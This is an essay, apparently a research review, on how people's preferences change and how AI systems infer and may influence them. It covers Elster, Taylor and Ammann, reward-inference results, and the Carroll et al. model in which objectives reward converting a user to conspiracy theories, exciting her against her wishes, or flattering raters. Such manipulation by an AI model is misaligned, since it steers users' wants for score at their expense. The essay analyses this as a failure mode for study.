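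The result therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to them. The method also assumes that a 9 means the same to a parent as to someone without children. If becoming a parent made someone more excitable about everything, his higher rating might reflect a change in how he uses the scale. Even if we solve these problems, a weighted average gives someone a way to choose when his selves disagree, but it doesn't show that any of them has better values than the others.

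### How the change came about

The case of the pill in the coffee suggests that we should consider how a change happens as well as its result. Pettigrew (2021) says in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. But several have tried to distinguish good ways of changing from bad ones.

Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's wants have adjusted to what he can get, without his intending it or noticing. Suppose a woman at a firm that never promotes women gradually stops wanting to be a partner. She is less frustrated, her remaining desires fit together better, and she may be glad that she no longer minds. The change does well by several of the earlier standards, but she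 learned nothing about what partnership is like from the firm's refusal to promote women.

Elster contrasts this with deliberately shaping one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning from experience. He suggests that we can often tell adaptation from learning by whether the change reverses when the options change back. If the woman's desire returns as soon as the firm begins promoting women, her loss of interest was probably sour grapes. The lawyer had been a partner, so she should remain uninterested even if offered the job again.

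One objection to Elster is that adapting to a loss can be sensible. A runner who loses the use of his legs may be much happier once he stops longing to run marathons. Elster can agree, because a faulty process doesn't always produce a bad desire. He argues that contentment produced by such a process is not evidence that the runner has lost nothing.

The philosopher Charles Taylor also judges a change by the step that led to it. In "Explanation and Practical Reason", he argues that we can show that one view is better than another without showing that it is correct by some absolute standard. He calls this reasoning in transitions. In his example, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can resent a person they love. When he realizes that people can feel both, he sees that he does love her. Joe has reason to trust his new view because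 he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

The lawyer might have taken a similar step. Perhaps she had never distinguished wanting to do the work from wanting to be admired for it, and saw the difference only when admiration failed to make the work bearable. But people who join a cult also feel they have escaped an error. Taylor's defender can answer that a feeling of insight isn't enough, and that we should also be able to say what the error was. Joe couldn't return to his old doubt by the same kind of step, because he would have to become confused again. This rules out many false conversions. But a follower of Hume will point out that Joe's error was a belief about love. The method is less useful when someone's basic desires change and there is no confusion to clear up.

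Agnes Callard's account of aspiration better fits someone who sets out to love jazz, since he needn't be confused about anything. Aspirants work towards a value they can't yet fully appreciate, guided by what Callard, as Ammann quotes her, calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". The man who listens to free jazz for a year can't yet hear what its admirers hear, but he suspects there is something to hear. Callard thinks he can be acting rationally even though his present desires don't fully justify the effort.

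But if nothing is good independently of what people want, it is unclear what the aspirant indirectly grasps. A man might also vaguely sense that there is something fine about being feared, and train himself for years to enjoy frightening people. Callard can say that his sense is mistaken, but this relies on the facts about goodness that the other standards were meant to avoid. Without those facts, aspiration still differs from conditioning because the person directs the change himself. That may be a reason to respect the change, but it doesn't show that the change is an improvement.

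### Self-determination

Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment, bases her criterion for *legitimate* change on this feature. In this view, whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how far the person determined the process herself and whether she could slow it down, stop it or redirect it, whatever the new values are.

Ammann compares two people who end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both acquire the same taste, so the difference between them can't lie in what they now value. Daniel could have stopped at any point, while the cult deliberately undermined Elsa's ability to stop.

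A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz because an online recommendation system keeps showing him videos about it. He never set out to like jazz, and the system may exploit compulsive habits, but nobody coerces him. Ammann considers his case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The woman who craves the watch is in much the same position, because she could have looked away from the advertisements but may not have known they were changing what she wanted.

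The criterion has to include both whether a person could stop if she wanted to and whether she could still question the change while it was happening. A skilful cult might meet the first condition, because it can let members leave freely once it has removed their wish to.

The legitimacy criterion also seems to rule out some changes that people have good reason to want. A drinker might choose a clinic because it won't let him leave for a month. In one sense he can't correct his course, although he knew this when he chose the clinic. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good changes, but she thinks this is worthwhile because abandoning it could lead to much worse outcomes. That is a reason to use the criterion when deciding how people may influence one another. But a legitimate change isn't always an improvement, since Daniel might have used the same weeks of patient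 effort to acquire a taste for gambling.

### Three cases

The table applies these standards to the lawyer, the man who listened to free jazz for a year, and the woman who saw the watch advertisements.

| Standard | She stops wanting to be a partner | He comes to love free jazz | She comes to crave the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on other desires | Better by what she wants now, worse by what she wanted as a graduate | Better if it gives him more to share with friends, worse if it crowds out things he wants more | Worse if paying for the watch thwarts stronger desires |
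| Full information | Better if the job itself, and not depression, caused her disappointment | Unclear, because he could have acquired many other tastes instead | Worse if an informed adviser would not want her to have the craving |
| Earlier self's approval | Probably worse, since she worked for years to become a partner | Better, since he set out to acquire the taste | No verdict, since she had never thought about watches |
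| Later self's approval | Better if she is glad to have lost the desire | Better if he is glad to have the taste | Better if the advertisements also made her glad to want it |
| Weighted average of selves | Depends on the weights | Better if both selves favour it | Depends on the weights |
| Process | Acceptable, since she responded to first-hand experience of the job | Acceptable, since he chose to listen and could have stopped | Doubtful, since the advertisements changed her without informing her |

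## What does a system assume when it infers changing preferences?

We know why the lawyer, the jazz listener and the woman with the watch came to want different things because we were told their histories. An AI system often has only a record of someone's choices, such as that of the man who switched to lentils after three years of ordering steak. Its designer therefore has to assume something about why the choices changed.

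### From choices to a reward function

To fit a reward function to a person's choices, the designer leaves some of the function's numbers unknown, such as how much the person values an evening at the opera. The designer then adds a rule for how people choose, given those numbers.

The most common rule makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

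*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that β sets how reliably the person picks the option that is best by their own standards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose a user goes out ten evenings a month, each time to the opera or a film, and β is 1. Under the rule, she will choose opera 20 per cent of the time if it is worth 1.39 less to her than film, half the time if the two are worth the same, and 80 per cent of the time if opera is worth 1.39 more. The system first treats these three possibilities as equally likely. In the first month she goes to the opera twice. By Bayes's rule, the probability that opera is worth less to her than film rises from 33 to 87 per cent, the probability that she values both equally falls to 13 per cent, and the probability that opera is worth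 more falls almost to zero.

In the second month she goes to the opera on eight evenings out of ten. What should the system expect in the third?

### Four explanations of the same evenings

Perhaps her preference never changed and she just chooses erratically. The two months then form one sample of 20 evenings, ten of them at the opera. The same calculation gives a 98 per cent probability that she values both equally, so the system should expect her to choose opera half the time.

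Pure noise explains her choices badly. If we assume beforehand that every rate of opera-going from 0 to 1 is equally likely, her choices favour a separate rate for each month over a single rate by about 16 to 1. They are less help in deciding between the other explanations.

One of these is drift, in which she used to prefer film and now prefers opera. The system should then expect a rate of 0.8 and largely ignore the first month. She chose well in both months, given what she wanted at the time.

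She may instead have been learning about a taste she had all along. She had assumed opera would bore her, went twice, and found she loved it. The expected rate is again about 0.8. But if she had known her taste in the first month, she would have gone to the opera about eight times, so about six of her film evenings were mistakes.

Finally, suppose the platform began promoting opera at the top of her screen between the two months. Tests on other users show that this raises an indifferent user's rate of choosing opera from 50 to 80 per cent, equivalent to adding 1.39 to opera's apparent value. If we subtract 1.39 from opera's apparent value in her second month, she values opera and film equally, and her rate should fall to 50 per cent when the promotion ends. A promotion that raised an indifferent user's rate to 94 per cent would explain the whole change, and her rate should then return to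 20 per cent.

| Assumption | Expected rate of opera next month | Which choices are suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with noise | 0.5 | None in particular, as she values both equally |
| Drift | 0.8 | None |
| Learning a fixed taste | About 0.8 | About six film evenings in the first month |
| Promotion | 0.5 or even 0.2, once it ends | Some opera evenings in the second month |

A system makes the same forecast whether it assumes that the user's taste drifted or that she was learning, but the assumption affects whether her later preference may overrule her earlier one. Suppose she had told the system in the first month never to suggest opera. If her taste drifted, obeying her served her well until she changed. If she was learning, obeying her kept her from something she would have loved, and the system might have done better to ask whether she wanted to try opera once. The system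 also has some reason to suggest opera to a new user whose record looks like her first month if she was learning, but none if her taste drifted.

Whether an earlier or later preference better measures how well off someone is may depend on why the preference changed. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a work in economics, considers people whose preferences change between finding out about their options and choosing one. If the change comes from giving in to temptation, the earlier preference seems the right measure. If it comes from altered circumstances, such as illness or parenthood, the later one does. Two users who stop going out in the evening might leave identical records, although one has a new baby and the other keeps giving in to the temptation to stay home.

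### Better informed, or different values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. If so, a preference can change because the person has become better informed or because their values have changed.

Suppose the opera-goer has always liked stories she can follow. She avoided opera because she doesn't speak Italian, and then she discovered that theatres project a translation above the stage. Her new preference is informed, since she would have had it earlier if she had known about the translations. A system with information about the translations and her taste in stories could have predicted this preference, and could have tested the prediction by telling her about the translations in the first month.

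Now suppose she knew about the translations all along. She used to want relaxing evenings, but since her father died she has wanted evenings that move her. This looks like a genuine change of values. No fact about opera would have led her to choose it before, so the system would have had no grounds for treating her later preference as what she really wanted then. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change.

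The distinction is harder to draw when the information is an experience. A moving evening at *La Traviata*, like the graduate's year of law, might reveal a taste or create one. A system that sees only the opera-goer's bookings is less able than she is to tell which happened.

### Complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough

A longer record of someone's behaviour would help with some of these questions. For example, a taste that someone has finished learning should stay the same, whereas a drifting one may keep changing. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour can never settle these questions without further assumptions.

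They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. They then suppose that the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, *any* reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. The opera-goer might be:

- someone who wants to do exactly what she does, and plans perfectly;
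- someone who wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option by her own lights;
- someone who wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever her reward function was.

Changing β from 1 to −1 in the exponential rule gives the perverse version. If she spends eight evenings out of ten at the opera, we then infer that opera is worth 1.39 *less* to her than film.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a system can't rule out these silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and the three silly ones contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation must also include the strength of each of her biases in each situation. In one experiment they cite, thinking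 about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such details.

Parts of this argument are informal. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. But reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so the system can't even use simplicity to determine whether she loves opera or hates it.

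People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These can't come from observing behaviour alone. One such assumption is that people tend to choose what is better for them, which is what giving β a positive value means.

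Discounting the promoted evenings is another assumption. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person whose behaviour changes under manipulation. We can say that her reward function stayed the same and the manipulation overrode it, or that she now rationally pursues a new reward function. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the opera-goer's bookings whether the promotion overrode their preferences or changed them.

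### Evidence from outside the record

Looking at how someone reaches a decision may help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. Her call is consistent with two opposite desires. She may want the money and have gone by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens.

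If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards and calls when it expects to win, or studies Bob's behaviour and calls when it expects to lose. We would still have to know which part of the program represents winning. If Alice were human, we would need to find the corresponding parts of her brain.

Response times are easier to collect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that when a system sees only which of two options people prefer, it can't adapt correctly to a new kind of preference, however much data it has. Adding response times solves this problem in theory, because they carry information about how strong a preference is. But this relies on another assumption about how people choose, namely how their speed relates to the strength of their preference. Response times also wouldn't explain why a preference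 is strong. The opera-goer might book instantly because she loves opera or because the promoted button is the first one she sees.

The system could also ask her. If she says "I never knew I'd like it", that is some evidence of learning. But people can be wrong about why they chose something. When experimenters secretly swapped the jam people had chosen for the one they had rejected, many didn't notice and explained why they preferred it.

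### Models of people who err

Designers can put more realistic assumptions about people into the choice rule. An early example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), allows for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by dividing the value of an outcome *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because 110 ÷ 2 is 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind on the thirtieth day.

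Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks by an imaginary person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't allow for temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts. Theirs gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, since he may have set out for it and given in when he passed the doughnut shop. It can also allow for the possibility that someone walked towards a noodle shop because they didn't know it was closed.

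Evans and colleagues then showed similar walks to 120 people, along with earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. Participants also favoured explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is good evidence that the model interprets behaviour as people do. It can't show that the interpretation is correct, because the walker was imaginary and we would expect observers who share normative assumptions to agree.

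### Models of people who are learning

The walker had fixed preferences and knew what they were. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how to help someone who is still learning what they want. A multi-armed bandit is like a slot machine with several levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round, the person asks for a lever, a robot decides which one to pull, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees the requests but not the payouts.

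A robot can help a person who already knows the best lever but sometimes asks for the wrong one by pulling whichever lever they have requested most. The same policy can fail permanently if the person is still learning which lever is best. Suppose a user sees one poor opera, concludes that film is better, and starts asking for films. The system books only films from then on, so she never sees a good opera and never asks for one. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a robot can get stuck in this way. One remedy is for the robot to keep trying every lever, but less and less often.

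They also ran simulations with four levers and 50 rounds. One simulated learner usually asked for the lever that had done best so far and occasionally picked at random. A robot with the correct model of this learner raised the total payout by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the learner already knew the best lever lowered it by 3.95. This mistaken assumption made the robot worse than no robot for four of the five kinds of learner they tried. Assuming the wrong kind of learning often did harm too.

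The learners that did best alone were not always the easiest to help. One simple learner keeps asking for the same lever after a win and switches after a loss. It does badly alone, but the robot can infer the last payout from each request. With help, it lost only slightly more than the best unaided learner, 3.5 against 3.2.

These learners were all computer programs, and Chan and colleagues say that research on real people is still needed. Their model also assumes, like the theory of adaptive utility, that trying an option never changes its value to the person.

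### Models of drift

Recent methods more often assume drift. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt a standard way of training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They give older choices less weight, multiplying it by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each step back in time. If each step is a month, the expected rate for the opera-goer is:

(8 + 2γ) ÷ (10 + 10γ)

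This is 0.5 if γ is 1, 0.6 if γ is 0.5, and about 0.75 if γ is 0.1. So the value of γ is an assumption about how quickly old preferences go out of date.

In tests on simulated drift, the method did better than methods that ignore time, and it did as well as the standard method when preferences had not drifted. Son and colleagues say that they treat present preferences as the most important. Their tests show that the method can follow a change, but not that it should. If the platform promoted opera in the second month, the method would give most weight to the choices that the promotion affected.

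*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps old preferences instead of letting them fade. It assumes that a user has a hidden preference state that can change with every interaction. In theory, the system should update its probabilities for this state by Bayes's rule, but in practice a trained language model writes short records, each with a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and its status. A preference can be active, superseded by a later one, or retracted because the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. A retracted preference may still be true, since someone who tells the assistant to forget about spicy food may still like it.

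These records distinguish several things that a discount treats alike, such as a lasting taste and a request for oat milk in one delivery. But none of the three statuses means "mistaken from the start". If the opera-goer learned what she had always liked, the system would presumably mark her preference for film as superseded, just as it would if her taste had drifted.

Even following a change in preferences is hard for current models. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on simulated users with six months of conversations. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The models had to choose which of five answers suited the user's current preference. The best model was right 52.8 per cent of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the outdated answer more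 often than if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong answers. Li and colleagues kept only hard questions, so the scores don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points, which suggests that their main difficulty was inferring the change.

By design, each simulated user in the benchmark has one current preference, and the right answer is the one that serves it. To make the changes in preference realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. They looked at 470 planned events that then took place or began. After 17.5 per cent of these events, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. But comparing answers before and after an event doesn't show that the event changed them, because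 people also answer the same question differently when nothing much has happened.

### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with moral choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life to be gained. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

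On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed more often when the choice was difficult for them, when they took more features into account and when they thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes are more than random noise. But the exponential rule predicts the effect of difficulty even if preferences are fixed, because it makes the choice nearly random when two options are worth nearly the same to someone.

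Other results are harder to explain by noise alone. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. If choices varied only because of noise, the time between sessions should make no difference.

The researchers then sorted people by how stable their answers and their fitted models were:

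| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They narrowed their focus in the same way, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each one |

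The researchers divided people at the median, so about half count as unstable on each measure, however stable people were overall. The differences between the groups are more informative and suggest that people's answers changed for different reasons.

The study can't show what those reasons were. People who narrowed their focus may have been getting tired, in which case a system should probably go by their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to go by the later ones. People whose answers and models were both unstable may not have formed a settled view, or may not have been paying much attention. They answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable models.

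Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own choices, its error rate was up to 0.16 higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. With a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was only 0.05, but that model was less accurate for every group. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if a person gives an answer only 80 per cent of the time, no model can predict it with 90 per cent accuracy. But for the least stable group, models trained on a single session also became less accurate as more questions went by, and this decline was clear for three of the four sessions tested. This suggests some real change in how these people were choosing.

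The patients were hypothetical, the participants were not doctors, and two weeks is a short time for moral views to change. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. They had asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced their choices. The participants with the most stable answers gave the accounts that least matched their choices, probably because they named more features than they had used. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, but it suggests that a system can't rely only on people's own accounts of what changed.

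## What happens when the system can change what people want?

In the opera example, the platform's promotion made the user's preferences harder to infer. The same system could both infer preferences and decide what to promote. Suppose its designers score it by how satisfied users are with their evenings. It can raise its score by finding out what people want and supplying it, or by getting people to want whatever is easiest to supply. If opera tickets are scarce and films are not, a system that turns opera lovers into film lovers will have more satisfied users. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a system trained by trial and error does more of whatever has raised its score.

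*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is satisfied, but when she made her first request she might have been horrified by this outcome.

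### A model in which wants can change

Engineers usually describe a task like the assistant's as a Markov decision process, in which a single reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their model has five parts:

- a set of states, *s*, which describe the person's outward situation;
- a set of cognitive states, θ, which cover anything in the person that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
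- a set of actions, *a*, that the system can take;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action;
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores any step as a person in that cognitive state would score it.

Under the transition rule, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. The separate reward functions let a person in one cognitive state evaluate steps that happen when they are in another. For example, someone who isn't a fanatic can object to what the system would show them if they became one, even though they would enjoy it then.

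A policy specifies what the system does in each situation. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

People's cognitive states would change even if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it makes any sequence of these states more or less likely than it would have been under inaction. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. This definition includes side effects as well as influence that the system gains from directly, and it includes welcome influence, such as a good tutor's.

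It isn't always clear what inaction would be. A news feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he is back to normal by the next step. He scores each action as follows:

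| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Converted Bob wants it to always show them, even if he goes back to normal. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designers score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, starting with ordinary Bob. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob hates it. Each later one scores 100, because by then he wants it. Over *H* steps, always showing conspiracy theories scores 100*H* − 200, while doing nothing scores 10*H*.

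| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

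The total means something only if 100 points are worth the same to both Bobs, so it isn't enough to defend this result by saying that converted Bob really does enjoy the content. Pettigrew needed a similar assumption to average the ratings of a parent and a childless man. Letting ordinary Bob object more strongly wouldn't help either. If he could lower his −100 until converting him no longer gave the higher total, converted Bob could raise his 100 in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

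They also describe a case in which this way of scoring overrules both selves. An app can make its user more excitable. When she is calm, she gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being excited. When she is excited, she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both moods. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while exciting her twice and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The app therefore excites her, which neither self wants, because her excited self gives both options higher scores.

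### Would a shorter horizon help?

The horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up its score. With a horizon of one or two steps, the system leaves ordinary Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. A system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the person's long-run average score after it is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

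Short horizons cause other problems. A clickbait headline is more likely to get a click today, but it makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Some recommenders choose one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching during the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

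### Scoring by the preferences people start with

The designers could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences, so that the system gains nothing from satisfying new ones. This works if Bob doesn't start out as a conspiracy theorist, because the system never shows him a conspiracy theory. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. If he stopped being one, it would convert him again, despite his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants to remain one.

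A system that follows a person's initial preferences can also end up changing what that person wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. The best policy by his initial preferences is to get him writing and keep him at it, even though he would then score every step at −10. The change in what he wants would be a side effect of pursuing the outcome he initially ranks highest.

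Similarly, a system that served the law graduate's initial preferences would have helped her become a partner, and then kept urging her to stay after the job had persistently disappointed her.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives designers might choose. In the table, R(*t*, θ) is the score a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step *t*. This state is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step *t* and θ_H at the end. When outcomes are uncertain, the system maximises the expected value.

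| Objective | What the system maximises | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(*t*, θ_t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if there are three or more steps |
| Final reward | Σ R(*t*, θ_H) | People judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Σ R(*t*, θ_0) | A system that ignores changes has no reason to cause them | Keeps a converted Bob converted, and makes Derek a poet |
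| Natural shifts reward | Σ P(θ_t = θ if the system does nothing) × R(*t*, θ), adding over *t* and θ | Preferences can develop as they would have anyway | Makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people to develop in better ways |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(*t*, θ_t), using only policies that do not influence the person | The system can serve present wants safely once it cannot steer them | Excludes welcome influence, and often leaves only inaction |
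| Myopic reward | R(*t*, θ_t) at the present step only | A system that ignores the future cannot exploit it | Chooses clickbait, makes Derek a poet, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(*t*, θ_chosen) | One set of preferences is the right one | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still change a person who has it |
| ParetoUD | No sum, but a comparison with inaction for every θ | No past, present or possible self should lose out because the system exists | Often leaves only inaction |

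A system that maximizes final reward converts Bob in a single step, because only his verdict at the end counts. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he is converted and rates the step 100. If it does nothing, he rates the step 10. Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training language models is similar, because people rate answers after reading them, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering its raters or hiding things from them.

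ParetoUD allows only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the person would rate them at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. From these policies, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other allowed policy is rated higher in one cognitive state and at least as high in all the others. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, the system must do nothing, because ordinary Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories far below being left alone.

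All eight objectives either lead to influence that seems wrong in some example or are too cautious to be much use.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. When tired, Diana rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Yet many people who would object to converting Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

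If they are right about both cases, an objective that uses only the scores and the transition rule must be wrong about at least one, because it has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that the model leaves out something relevant and designers should add it. They answer that eliciting everything relevant from people is very hard in practice. They also note that nudging Diana may be paternalistic.

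Judging by the working test, the model's payoffs leave out two things, a standard and any sign of whether the person responded to evidence about it. Bob and Diana probably differ partly in their beliefs. If the theories Bob comes to accept are false, we have a reason to distrust his new verdict, whether or not desires can be mistaken. The model can't represent this reason because it combines beliefs and preferences in a single cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they say separating the two in practice is very hard.

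Even Diana's change may not be learning. If exercise reminds her how much she enjoys it, she has evidence about what satisfies her. If it only puts her in a mood in which she likes being nudged, her preference has changed without her learning anything. The nudge could still be good for her health.

### Which objective suits which kind of change?

Carroll and colleagues don't say how the choice of objective should depend on whether a change is learning. Suppose we know that the opera-goer has discovered a taste she always had. She can then judge her earlier film evenings better than she could at the time, which is a reason to score the system by her final preferences. But the system also affects what those preferences will be, and it scores as well by conditioning her as by letting her learn. Final reward is therefore suitable only if something else limits the system to changes that are learning.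 If her underlying taste is fixed and we know what it is, privileged reward avoids this problem, since the system can't raise its score just by getting her to approve. For changes of belief, Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that deceiving them doesn't raise the system's score.

If the change is a mere change, the later preference is no more correct than the earlier one, and coming first doesn't give the earlier one priority. Constrained real-time reward then seems the best fit. If a man's taste in shirts drifts from green to blue, the system buys him green shirts and then blue ones, and does nothing to speed up or prevent the drift. The drawback is that the system couldn't offer a smoker a pill to end his craving, since the craving would have continued without the system. To allow the pill but forbid the conversion of Bob,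 designers need a further standard, such as requiring that people direct the change themselves.

Often nobody can tell which kind of change it is. One response is to weigh the two verdicts by how likely each is to be right. Over ten steps, ordinary Bob gives conversion −1,000 and inaction 100, so he thinks conversion would leave him 1,100 points worse off. Converted Bob gives conversion 1,000 and inaction −1,000, so he thinks it would leave him 2,000 points better off. If *p* is the probability that his new verdict is the better one, the system should convert him when 2,000*p* > 1,100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.35. If *p* is between 0.35 and 0.5, the system would convert him even though his new verdict is probably the worse one, because converted Bob feels more strongly. The calculation again assumes that the two Bobs' points are worth the same.

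ParetoUD needs neither the probability nor the comparison, so it is the natural choice when nobody can determine them. But it would leave Diana on the couch, and it would forbid any lesson that a pupil currently rates as worse than being left alone. The net loss from this caution depends on how often systems could change people for the better and how often they would change them for the worse.

### Evidence from simulated users

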